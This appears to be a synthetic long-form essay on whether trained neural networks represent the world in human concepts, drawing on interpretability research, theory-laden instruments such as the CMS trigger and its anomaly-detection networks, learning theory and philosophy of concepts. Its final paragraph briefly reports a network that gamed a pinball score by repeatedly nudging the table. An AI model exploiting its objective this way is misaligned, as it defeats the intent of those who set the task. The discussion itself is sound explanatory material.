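# Whether learned AI systems represent the world in human concepts

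## What it would take for a machine to have a human concept

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It can learn to tell huskies from wolves if it is given enough labelled photographs, or to continue a sentence if it is given enough text. To do either, it has to draw distinctions among its inputs, and nobody tells it which ones to draw. Whether these match distinctions people use, such as fur, verb or promise, is an open question in machine learning and philosophy. Most of the evidence comes from interpretability, the field that tries to find out what happens inside trained networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of that field, says the difficulty is that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

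Timo Freiesleben (2023) observes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that if networks reach human concepts unaided, those concepts may just be a product of solving hard prediction problems. The question also matters in practice, because people who monitor AI systems look for things they can define, such as deception or harmful intent. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Xeno-Interpretability* that such categories may capture only part of a model's internal organisation.

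### How a network comes to sort things

When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explained its physics Nobel for work in this field, it described a network as a large collection of nodes joined by weighted couplings. Each node, or neuron, multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule, the activation function, to the total. A neuron with inputs 2 and 4 and weights 0.5 and −0.1 gets a total of 0.6. One common activation function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this neuron's output, called its activation, is 0.6.

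Neurons are arranged in layers. In an image network, the first layer receives pixel values, each later layer receives the activations of the one before, and the last outputs the answer, such as 0.93 for "sweater" and 0.07 for "shoe". A layer's activations form a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

Training sets the weights. A loss function turns each wrong answer into a penalty, and calculus shows which way to nudge each weight to make the penalty smaller:

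new weight = old weight − step size × (change in the loss per unit change in that weight)

Repeating this step over many examples is gradient descent. The procedure contains no instructions about sleeves or laces, but if distinguishing two kinds of input lowers the loss, the weights tend to shift towards values that distinguish them. Language models train by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model predicts better if it separates passages about the Golden Gate Bridge from passages about the Brooklyn Bridge, so it acquires the distinction without anyone programming it in.

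Nor does the machinery restrict a network to distinctions that people would find intelligible. A theorem of 1989 shows that a network of only two layers, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. (Whether training will find the right weights is another matter, as Freiesleben points out.)

Interpretability researchers call the properties that a network tracks its features, but they use the word loosely. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay on the field, collects examples from two influential papers, in which a feature is sometimes the redness of an image and sometimes a curve detector inside the network. Philosophers of mind distinguish between a representation's content and its vehicle. The content is what the representation is about, such as a dog's snout, and the vehicle is whatever inside the system carries that content,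 as lines on a map stand for a coast. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend keeping the two apart, because what a network represents and where it does so are separate questions, and a network could well have the concept of a dog without having a neuron dedicated to dogs.

The vehicle is often a direction in the space of activations, which assigns each neuron a fixed weight. To measure how strongly the feature is present, one multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight and adds up the results. Directions may overlap, and according to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this overlap to store more features than they have neurons. That would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition as a hypothesis, and they treat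 the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation that sometimes fails.

### What a concept does

Concepts are crucial to categorisation, inference, memory and learning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005). This is fairly uncontroversial, but there is less agreement about what concepts are. Psychologists first took a concept to be a definition. Eleanor Rosch proposed prototypes instead, sets of typical properties, which is why a penguin counts as a bird but an odd one. Others proposed stored examples or small theories. The theory view fits the finding that children insist a skunk that comes to look and behave like a cat is still a skunk. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that the field has come to accept a role for prototypes, examples and theories, with people using different ones on different occasions. So the absence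 of anything like a dictionary definition in a network is not a strong objection to its having human concepts, since people often don't store definitions either.

Freiesleben avoids the dispute by defining concepts through two functions. The first is sorting, as when the concept of a metro distinguishes systems like those in Munich and London from other things. The second is supporting tasks. A child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen before. She may also have the concept only in part, so that she can add positive numbers but fails when one of the numbers is negative.

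Freiesleben defines a human concept as one that at least one human being uses and can communicate about effectively. Which concepts qualify changes over time. A century ago *smartphone* was not a human concept, and hunters of 100,000 years ago probably had concepts that nobody now understands. People can also communicate about a concept without having a single word for it. A non-human concept is then a regularity that a network represents and uses but that no person yet has a concept for. The term is coherent if concepts are defined without reference to people, as they are by Barez and colleagues, who define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts.

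### When part of a network represents a concept

Freiesleben sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The first, coactivation, requires the part to become active when the model processes instances of the concept. The second, functional role, requires that removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network would fail at sums it used to get right.

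Coactivation alone is weak evidence that a system has a concept. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels in how scientists talk about representation. At the loosest, anything that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter level requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals and in a form that later processing could use. Signals leaving the retina fall short of this because they contain an object's identity only in a tangled form. The strictest level requires that the system actually use the information. Freiesleben's second condition belongs at this level, and much of the published evidence does not meet it. He objects to claims about single neurons because many of these neurons coactivate only weakly and matter little when removed.

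In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, that seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz describe how the team tested this. The direction became active for many descriptions of the bridge, in several languages, and for pictures of it. It might still have represented bridges or famous landmarks in general, so the team also checked when it was most active, and found that its strongest activations occurred only when the bridge was present. When they fixed the activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude steered every conversation back to the bridge, and said that it was the bridge when asked about its physical form. Both conditions therefore seem to hold. However, the activation never gets that high in ordinary use, so the experiment shows that the direction can affect the output, but not how much it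 normally does. Switching the direction off would test that more directly.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, also requires that the network be able to get the concept wrong. In one of her invented examples, a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can misrepresent a word. *Representation in large language models (2025)* rejects the requirement, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing and so need not be part of a test. The requirement does seem useful in one kind of case. Suppose part of a network becomes active for wolves in snow and also for snow with no wolf in it. Without some account of error, we cannot tell whether that part is a bad wolf detector or a good snow detector.

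### Sweaters and shoes

Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It might use shape, which defines the two classes. It might use cues that suggest a class without defining it and that people use too, such as shoelaces or the pleats of a sweater. It might use reliable cues that people ignore, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters. Or it might use accidental features of the dataset, such as a colour, a fabric or the background in the photographs of shoes.

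A network could score well on pictures from the same collection by relying on shape, texture, background or cues that people ignore. Only an unusual picture can reveal which it uses. A knitted slipper has the shape of a shoe but the texture of a sweater, and a sweater lying on a shoe-shop floor has a background typical of shoes. Some networks do rely on accidental features of their training pictures. One well-known classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. But networks must also learn more than the quirks of one dataset, because engineers routinely reuse parts of a network trained for one task in another, with excellent results. Changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can also flip a network's answer, which is evidence that networks use cues people ignore.

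Whether a network relies on the same cues as people is a separate question from whether people have concepts for the cues it uses, so the cases don't fall on a single scale from human to non-human concepts. Evidence on the first question is often mistaken for evidence on the second. Snow is a human concept, though the husky classifier used it for the wrong task. "Knitted" is a human concept too, even if nobody needs it to recognise a sweater. A texture counts as non-human only if it is a pixel pattern that no person has a concept for.

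### How human concepts get in

A network that tells sweaters from shoes gets those two categories from the people who labelled its training pictures. This is the most direct way to inherit human concepts, but it does not extend far into the network's internal representations, because nobody labelled parts of the objects, such as laces.

Text carries much more information about human concepts. People wrote most of what large language models train on, and later stages of training adjust the models to human instructions, preferences and evaluations. Pierucci and colleagues argue that models may well contain distinctions foreign to us, but they grant that this training should produce a large overlap with human categories. For example, separating the Golden Gate Bridge from other bridges lowers a model's loss because people write different things about it.

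The choice of data also affects which concepts a system learns, though less visibly. Learning a distinction lowers the loss only if the data contain both sides of it, and people decide what to collect, how to frame it and what to discard. The system's design also builds in human knowledge. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, only neighbouring nodes connect, which reflects some of what engineers knew about pictures before training. The most extreme designs force the whole computation through a list of concepts that people drew up in advance.

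Human concepts can also come from the vocabulary of the person interpreting the network, but this puts them in the description of the network and not in the network itself. Many methods need a researcher to name a concept before searching for it, so the concepts they find are ones the researcher has already named. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017 and called the sentiment neuron, because it followed the positive or negative tone of a text reasonably well. They would rather give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from what people mean by sentiment.

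The bias can also have the opposite effect, making a tidy network look messy. Freiesleben reproduces images generated to excite one neuron as strongly as possible, in which people see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. An observer with those three concepts will call the neuron polysemantic, but one with a single concept covering all three, if one exists, would see nothing odd. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation (2026)* generalizes this point by treating a concept as a set of inputs, so that whether a neuron looks mixed depends on which sets people already have names for.

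### Three answers and what each predicts

If a network inherits a concept from humans, changing the human source should change the concept. For example, Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue, where English has one. If networks inherit this distinction, a model trained on Russian text should separate the two blues more sharply than one trained on English text, and we would have no particular reason to expect a network trained without labels or text to divide blue at the same point.

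If models instead converge on a concept because the world or the task favours it, the concept should survive such changes. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning (2025)* states this expectation for networks of different design, which should arrive at similar representations if they are discovering real patterns. The evidence so far is mixed. Barez and colleagues find support for the claim that different models develop similar computational patterns, but they call the evidence for convergence in the models' internal representations fragile. Two models trained on the same web pages may also agree because they share a human source, so comparisons between learners without a shared source are more informative. *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* questions whether agreement between models shows that they represent the structure of reality. Pierucci and colleagues note that two systems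 could converge on a distinction for which people have no adequate description, in which case the shared concept would not be a human one.

The remaining possibility is that the network has concepts that no person has. If so, researchers should find parts of the network that they can identify repeatedly, that change the output in a regular way when manipulated, and that every proposed human description fits poorly. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised top players and may have rested on a pattern that no person had thought of. They are right to say only that it may have, because a surprising move is only behaviour and nobody has isolated the pattern behind it. Finding parts that resist description would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers may not have tried hard enough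 to describe them.

Some expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models grow, since it seems to have narrowed as models approached human performance. Hewitt and colleagues reply that it will probably widen again once systems surpass people.

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that people use only a small share of the concepts that are useful for pure prediction. A single image classifier could take the category *apron* from its labels, use textures that nobody has a concept for, and have edge detectors in its early layers that closely match the ones engineers once designed by hand. The edge detectors look like the best candidate for convergence, although engineers made them easier to learn by designing the network to connect neighbouring pixels.

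## Human theory built into scientific instruments

Engineers built assumptions into devices long before neural networks existed, and philosophers of science have long argued about how far those assumptions limit what a device can detect. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. The same light reaches both men's eyes, but Tycho, who thinks the Sun circles the Earth, sees the Sun rise, while Kepler, who thinks the Earth turns, sees the horizon drop away from a stationary Sun. Hanson called seeing theory-laden, meaning that what people observe depends partly on the theories they already hold.

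Thomas Kuhn added historical cases in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Astronomers had recorded Uranus as a star at least seventeen times before William Herschel noticed in 1781 that it looked like a disc, and even he first announced it as a comet. Kuhn also wrote that a student looking at a photograph of particle tracks sees broken lines where a physicist sees familiar events.

In 1934, the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard wrote that instruments are theories made material. For example, the makers of old mercury fever thermometers spaced the degree marks evenly because they assumed that mercury expands evenly as it warms. The designers also judged that doctors need only the peak temperature, so they narrowed the tube to hold the mercury at its highest point. A nurse also relies on theory when reading 39 °C as a fever. The nurse can correct a misreading by looking again,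 but can't recover the temperatures that the thermometer did not keep.

### One crossing in 4,300

Selection matters most where an instrument produces far more data than anyone can store. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva, collides bunches of protons inside detectors such as CMS. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, switched it off in June 2026 for an upgrade that will last until 2030, so the latest figures come from the run that has just ended.

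Proton bunches can cross inside CMS 40 million times a second. Some places in the beam are empty, so the average is about 30 million, according to the CMS Collaboration's *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026). A system called the trigger selects which crossings to keep, in two stages. The first, Level 1, consists of custom electronics that must accept or reject each crossing within about four microseconds. It uses coarse readings from the calorimeters, which measure energy, and from the detectors for muons, heavy relatives of the electron that pass through most of the apparatus. It has no information about tracks near the collision point, so it cannot tell an electron from a photon. Up to 110,000 crossings a second pass this stage.

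The high-level trigger is a farm of computers that runs a faster version of the software physicists later use for analysis. It applies hundreds of selection algorithms, and in 2024 it kept roughly 7,000 crossings a second. Level 1 thus passes about 1 crossing in 270, and the high-level trigger keeps about 1 in 16 of those. Overall:

30,000,000 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 4,300

CMS keeps about one crossing in 4,300, or 0.02%. In 2024, each crossing contained 57 collisions on average, for a total of about 1.7 billion collisions a second. Since the trigger keeps or drops each crossing whole, it keeps about the same fraction of collisions, but most of those are kept only because they happened in the same crossing as a more interesting one.

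Physicists decide in advance what counts as interesting. In 2024, the level-1 trigger combined 141 purpose-built algorithms, with conditions such as an energetic muon or a large total momentum in jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce. One algorithm keeps every crossing whose jets exceed a certain total momentum, whatever produced them, so a heavy particle that nobody had predicted could easily pass. *Unveiling Hidden Physics at the LHC* (2021) therefore overstates the problem when it says that standard triggers can reveal only theories that the field already knows, or that are popular enough to have their own trigger. The criticism is fairer for new particles that leave faint or oddly shaped signals.

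### How the trigger can lose a particle

Several theories, including some about dark matter, predict particles that travel a measurable distance before they decay. In *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026), the CMS Collaboration explains that its standard trigger algorithms generally assume that particles decay at once, because searching for tracks that could start anywhere takes much longer.

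Suppose a long-lived particle decays into muons half a metre from the beam. The detector's magnet bends each muon's path, and the less a path bends, the more momentum the muon has. To estimate the momentum quickly, the standard level-1 algorithm assumes that each muon started at the beam line. That assumption is wrong for these muons and makes their paths seem more sharply bent than they are, so the algorithm underestimates their momentum. If the estimates fall below the threshold and nothing else in the crossing passes, CMS permanently loses the event, even though the muons left good signals in the detector.

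In the central part of the detector, engineers wrote the beam-line assumption into the algorithm. Elsewhere, they trained the algorithms on muons from particles that decay at once, and the algorithms learned the assumption from those examples. This is a clear case of a learned system acquiring a human expectation through the choice of training data.

The high-level trigger causes further losses because its standard track-finding is much less efficient for particles produced more than about a centimetre from the beam axis. From 2022, CMS introduced new triggers for long-lived particles, some of which do not assume that particles come from the beam line. For one simulated particle that decays into muons, adding these triggers raised efficiency by a factor of two to four, depending on the particle's mass and lifetime. In an October 2024 run, triggers for long-lived particles selected 586 crossings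 a second for full recording, 389 of which would not have passed any other kind of trigger.

However, physicists could write these triggers only because they had already thought of long-lived particles. They also measured the improvement largely on simulated examples. Physicists can't simulate a signal that nobody has imagined, so a trigger could discard such a signal without anyone noticing.

### Triggers without a named target

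In 2024 CMS began selecting events with two algorithms, AXOL1TL and CICADA, that do not target any particular particle. Both build on the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. CMS trained them on "zero-bias" crossings, which it records regardless of what they contain. Most of these are ordinary, so the networks learn to reconstruct ordinary crossings well, and a poor reconstruction suggests something unusual.

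Level 1 leaves little time for this, so the 2024 version of AXOL1TL ran only the compressing half. Its training includes a penalty that pulls the compressed values towards zero, and unusual crossings tend to end up further away. The anomaly score adds up the squares of these values:

score = μ₁² + μ₂² + …

A crossing with the values 0.1 and −0.2 would score 0.05, and one with 2 and −1 would score 5. The trigger keeps crossings that score above a threshold, which people set according to how much data they can store. Giacalone (2026) reports in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* that the 2025 version uses the reconstruction error as the score instead, and that it picks up most of the simulated test signals more efficiently at the same rate. CICADA takes a different shortcut by training a small network to predict the score that a larger autoencoder would give.

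AXOL1TL still depends heavily on human concepts. Slides by Quinnan (2024) list its inputs as the missing momentum in the crossing and the momentum and direction of up to four electrons or photons, four muons and ten jets. Earlier algorithms sort the readings into these categories, so if they underestimate a muon's momentum, AXOL1TL receives the wrong number. CICADA receives its data before this sorting. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) describes its input as an image of 18 by 14 pixels showing how much energy reached each region of the calorimeters. People chose that grid too, and it includes nothing from the muon detectors. Both algorithms also rely on the assumption that interesting events look rare, so a new particle whose decays resembled ordinary collisions would get a low score.

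In *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026), the CMS Collaboration reports that the two algorithms selected more than four billion events during 2024. Every other level-1 algorithm would have rejected almost 740 million of these, or fewer than one in five. The collaboration acknowledges that both algorithms favour crossings with many particles and large momenta, which ordinary triggers usually catch. The events that the other algorithms would have rejected are more valuable because they include crossings below the lowest thresholds of the existing triggers.

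To check AXOL1TL, CMS looked at pairs of muons in the events it selected. Two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, stood out, and the rarer Z boson was more strongly enriched. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, takes this as evidence that an algorithm with no model information concentrates on events a physicist would find interesting. "No model information" overstates the case, because AXOL1TL receives muons as ready-made objects. The result shows that its scores are sensible for known physics, but nobody has yet searched these events for new particles. ATLAS, the LHC's other large general-purpose detector, also has an anomaly trigger, called GELATO, but according to Giacalone it was passing only one event a second at level 1, against a target of 500.

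Results from data that CMS had already stored give a better idea of what a search loses by having no target. Vami describes a search for unusual jets that used five anomaly-detection methods, none of which found a significant excess. In tests with simulated signals, every method did better than a search that ignored the jets' internal structure, but none did as well as a search designed for the right signal. A conventional selection for jets with two prongs helped to find a two-pronged signal, but it was markedly worse than no selection at all when the signal had three prongs.

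One of these types of method also picked out the top quark from real data without labels. The inputs that mattered most were still quantities physicists had designed, including a score for how likely a jet is to come from a bottom quark.

### The ozone readings

A popular story about the ozone hole seems to show the same danger. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey announced that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen steeply. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, but according to the story, NASA missed the hole because the satellite's software had thrown away the low readings as impossible.

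Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on the NASA data, give a different account. The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the usual measure of the ozone overhead, as possible errors, but it did not delete them. In 1984 the team noticed many flagged readings over Antarctica for October 1983. They compared them with readings from a ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed about 300 units. They suspected that the satellite was wrong, but the error was in the ground readings. By the time Farman's paper appeared, the NASA team had already submitted a summary of its findings for a conference that August.

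Theory played a part here, since scientists had decided which values were plausible and flagged the others as doubtful. This affected how people read the data, but the satellite data were kept. The LHC's trigger also applies scientists' judgement about which data are worth having, but almost all the data it rejects are lost.

### Trusting instruments that contain theory

Instruments can still be useful despite the theory built into them. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people learned to use microscopes well before anyone had a correct theory of how they form images. His main example was small dots that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope. The instrument might have produced the dots, but a fluorescence microscope, which works by quite different physics, showed dots in the same places. It would be a remarkable coincidence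 if two unrelated processes produced the same false pattern. Comparing AXOL1TL with CICADA is a weaker check, because both use readings from the same calorimeters and CMS trained both on zero-bias crossings.

*Instruments in Scientific Practice*, part of a companion to the philosophy of technology, distinguishes an instrument's readings from their meaning. A conductivity meter will still show the same number after physicists change their theory, but they need a theory to recognise that number as a sign of superconductivity. The text also notes the objection that making even thermometers reliable was a long and difficult process.

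*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes a circular problem in testing thermometers: checking whether mercury expands evenly with temperature requires a thermometer that is already known to be reliable. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely. Regnault could therefore choose air without a settled theory of heat. His method can show that at least one thermometer is wrong, but it cannot prove that any of them is right.

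Another reply is that the theory used to build an instrument can differ from the theory people use it to test. A biologist looking at bacteria through a microscope relies on optics, and a mistaken belief about bacteria cannot have affected the lenses. This reply works well for most of the LHC's hardware, since nobody is using it to test the theory of magnets, but less well for the trigger, because physicists choose and tune many of its selections using the particle theories they want to test.

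They have ways to reduce this dependence. CMS runs some triggers with looser conditions, storing only a fraction of the events these accept, to measure how much the main triggers miss. It has also been testing a system that saves small summaries of crossings with no preselection. *Search for heavy long-lived charged particles with level-1 trigger scouting data* (2026) explains that in 2024 the system saved a summary of every crossing in one out of every fifteen turns of the beam. This removes the bias in which crossings CMS keeps, but the descriptions are still biased because the summaries consist of the muons, jets and other objects that level 1 has already identified.

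### Neither instrument nor expert

Networks like AXOL1TL are now part of the instrument itself. Eamon Duede, a philosopher of science, thinks scientists cannot trust such networks for the same reasons they trust a thermometer. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep networks, and asks what justifies them.

Duede argues that a good record on test data is not enough to show that a network is reliable. Networks that perform equally well in testing can behave very differently in use, and in many fields extreme cases are common enough that even a large test set will miss important ones. Scientists often cannot tell which networks will fail, because they cannot interpret the networks' inner workings in terms of what they are studying.

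Scientists have more reason to trust an instrument than its past success. Duede distinguishes instruments that exploit a lawlike physical process, such as mercury thermometers, from those that carry out a procedure scientists derived from theory, such as computer simulations. In both cases, the justification for trusting the output depends on scientists' relation to the process that produces it. Duede argues that scientists do not have that relation to the workings of a trained network. People write the training procedure, but not the procedure the network ends up using.

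Duede also rejects the comparison between networks and human experts. A scientist can reasonably accept a colleague's answer without repeating the work, and some researchers already describe AI systems as alien collaborators. But scientists relate differently to an expert's reasoning than to the processes inside a network, so Duede concludes that trust in networks must rest on something philosophically new.

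The argument depends on networks being opaque, so it would weaken if researchers could show that a network reaches its answers through concepts they understand. Duede also grants that opacity does not matter where people can check the output independently. For an anomaly trigger, that exception covers only part of the output. Physicists can use the full detector data to examine an event that AXOL1TL keeps, but they cannot examine crossings that every trigger rejects, apart from small unselected samples.

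## Arguments over whether learning needs, or leads to, human concepts

CMS trained its anomaly triggers without a target particle, but people still chose the inputs and the measure of what counts as unusual. In *Knowing and Guessing* (1969), the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that sorting objects by similarity always requires some choice of this kind. Without one, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, so the result is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

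### Three birds and eight classes

Take two swans, S and T, and a duckling, D. A class is any selection from the three, including none of them and all of them. Each bird is either in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes:

{ }, {S}, {T}, {D}, {S, T}, {S, D}, {T, D}, {S, T, D}

We can measure how alike two birds are by counting the classes that contain both. The swans share {S, T} and {S, T, D}. The first swan and the duckling share {S, D} and {S, T, D}, and the second swan and the duckling share {T, D} and {S, T, D}, so every pair shares two classes. With more birds, all pairs are still equally alike, because *n* objects form 2ⁿ classes and every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

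The two swans are more alike than a swan and the duckling only if some classes count for more than others. Suppose {S, T}, which we might call "white", counts three times. The swans then score 3 + 1 = 4, while each swan still scores 2 with the duckling. But the list of classes gives no reason for that weighting. We could equally give the extra weight to {S, D}, which might be the birds that hatched on a Tuesday. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made a similar point in 1985 about plums and lawnmowers, which have endless properties in common. For example, both weigh less than 10,000 kg, both weigh less than 10,001 kg, and neither can hear well.

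David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems (1996) give a related result for prediction. Suppose a learner has seen the correct labels for three pictures and must guess whether a fourth shows a sweater or a shoe. If every possible labelling of the four pictures is equally likely, the fourth is as likely to be a sweater as a shoe, whatever the first three are, so any learner will be right half the time on average. A learner can do better only if some labellings are more likely than others and it favours the more likely ones.

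So learning requires a bias, meaning a preference among possible classes that the data do not supply. This does not show that the bias must be human. Natural selection can favour a useful way of sorting things without anybody choosing it, and animals told food from danger long before there were people. Engineers choose a network's design, but designing it to process neighbouring pixels together does not give it the concept of a shoe. Both theorems also treat all possibilities as equal, which they are not in the actual world. If the world contains regularities, biases that fit them will do better than others, and quite different learners could end up with similar biases.

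### Whether machine learning needs theory

In a 2008 *Wired* article called "The End of Theory", Chris Anderson argued that enough data would make theory unnecessary. Most scientists would not go that far, but in *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) finds milder versions of this view among both scientists and philosophers. Andrews calls the underlying hope the theory-free ideal and argues that it is untenable. "Theory" here includes any domain knowledge and any way of conceptualising what one is studying.

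The argument starts with David Hume's problem of induction. No number of past sunrises guarantees another one tomorrow. To generalise from them, people have to assume something they have not observed, and they need a concept even to count separate mornings as instances of the same thing. Machine learning also generalises from examples, so it too needs assumptions. According to Andrews, people introduce these when they formulate the problem, collect the data, design the model, train it and judge its results.

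Andrews supports this with two case studies. One is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids. Besides the sequence, the program receives the known structures of similar proteins and an alignment of the sequence with those of related proteins. The alignment is useful because positions that tend to change together as proteins evolve probably touch in the folded protein. The main part of the network passes the alignment and a table of amino-acid pairs through 48 blocks, which use each to refine the other. The loss function has terms for the orientation of the amino acids and for violations of the geometry of their bonds. In a 2020 competition, the program's predictions came close to structures that biologists had determined by experiment. Andrews attributes this success to the biological knowledge in the system.

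The other case is a failure. Biologists can now measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of millions of cells, so each cell is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In a popular workflow, they compress the data to tens of dimensions, then flatten it into a two-dimensional plot with one of two programs, t-SNE or UMAP. They read clusters of dots as groups of similar cells. Supporters recommended the method as driven by data and free of human bias. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a shape they already knew. The plot hid the shape's structure and showed groups that did not exist.

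The plots illustrate Watanabe's point well, since the programs must use some measure of how far apart two cells are, and many users had not asked whether that measure suited their question. They are weaker evidence that the workflow lacked biology, because flattening so many dimensions into two will generally distort distances however much the user knows about cells. Knowledge of cells would help in deciding which distances to preserve, and Chari and Pachter recommend deciding that in advance. But one success with theory and one failure without it cannot show that theory is necessary.

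Termine, Ratti and Facchini press this objection in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*. They agree that AlphaFold contains a lot of biology, but deny that a model needs anything like that to be accurate. They also use "theory" more narrowly, to mean the knowledge, assumptions and vocabulary of the field in which scientists apply the model, which excludes statistics and engineering. They call a step in building a model theory-indifferent if modelers can do it without referring to that field.

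They contrast neural networks with a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or removed (by recovery or death). Someone has to know a good deal about disease to choose those three groups and the equations that connect them. Gradient descent works in the same way whether the network is predicting cancer or financial risk. Engineers often choose a network's design to suit the format of the data, so they might use the same type for brain signals and energy prices. Even the choice of what to measure in an image is becoming automatic. Researchers who wanted to detect psychiatric disorders from brain scans used to select quantities they knew were relevant, such as the thickness of the cortex, but a convolutional network can construct its own quantities from the pixels.

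Termine and colleagues imagine a network called Netty that has learned to detect signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. An engineer who knows nothing about knees could retrain it on knee scans to detect arthritis, perhaps adjusting a few settings. Applying an epidemic model to finance takes more knowledge, because someone has to judge whether financial risk spreads from one institution to another as a disease does.

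Netty still needs scans that people have labelled, and the labels carry doctors' concepts of arthritis and Alzheimer's. Termine and colleagues call this theory-infection, meaning that the model absorbs theory from its data even though nobody used that theory to build the model. They describe the infection as asymptomatic because it plays no part in how engineers set up or train the network. It can still cause serious problems later, as it did when CMS's muon algorithms learned the beam-line assumption from their training examples.

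Much of the dispute is therefore about where model-building begins. Andrews includes formulating the problem and collecting the data, while Termine and colleagues leave out data curation because other people usually do it beforehand. Both sides accept that theory shapes data and that scientists need theory to use a model's results. They disagree about whether someone with no knowledge of a field can build a good model for it once the data are ready. Termine and colleagues say yes, but they judge a model by its accuracy on new data of the same kind as its training data. Andrews's standard is higher, because it requires that scientists can draw sound conclusions about nature from the model. A version of Netty that relied on a quirk of one hospital's scanner could meet the first standard but not the second.

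Neither view settles which concepts a network learns. A team could build biological knowledge into a network and still get internal distinctions that no biologist recognises. Netty's engineer, who knew nothing about knees, might get a network that measures the gap between the bones, much as a radiologist would.

### Proxies for concepts

Some philosophers doubt that networks have concepts of any kind. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) uses a stricter definition than Freiesleben does: a concept is a fairly stable mental representation that its owner can revise and enrich by connecting it with other meaningful representations. The parrot Alex, which Irene Pepperberg studied, seems to have such concepts. Alex could report whether two objects, even unfamiliar ones, had the same colour or the same shape. The philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels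 argue that this ability requires a small net of concepts, covering at least two contrasting colours and two properties of another kind, such as shapes.

Boge suspects that networks have only what he calls functional concept proxies. A proxy is a part of the network that plays the same causal role as a concept in some tasks, but not in every task where the concept would. His main example comes from a 2018 study by David Bau and colleagues of a network that generates pictures. They found units that corresponded to trees, and the more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees the pictures contained. Those units therefore play the causal role of the concept *tree* when the network draws scenes.

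The same network also put greyish-violet smudges in its pictures, and the team traced these to particular units too. Boge argues that people would never learn to connect beds with these smudges, however many bedrooms they saw. If the network treats smudges and beds as equally typical of bedrooms, it has probably learned which pixels tend to occur together rather than what a bed is.

That conclusion seems too quick, because the smudges may have been a separate fault. Bau's team improved the pictures by switching off the units that caused the smudges, so whatever produced the beds evidently did not depend on those units. Similarly, people who see shimmering zigzags during a migraine do not lose the concept of a bed. Boge's definition is also broader than it looks. By its wording, Freiesleben's child who cannot yet add negative numbers might have only a proxy for addition. Boge wants to say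 that a proxy lacks meaning, but he defines it only by causal roles.

Boge presented his view as a caution about the networks of the time, and he expected that networks handling several kinds of input would be easier to credit with concepts. His main worry, which does not depend on the distinction, is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Machine-learning researchers speak of a Clever Hans problem when a network succeeds by using cues that will fail elsewhere, as the husky classifier did with snow. In another case, a network scored far better than people at a video pinball game. It kept the ball passing over a high-scoring switch by repeatedly nudging the table, which would have ended the game on a real machine.

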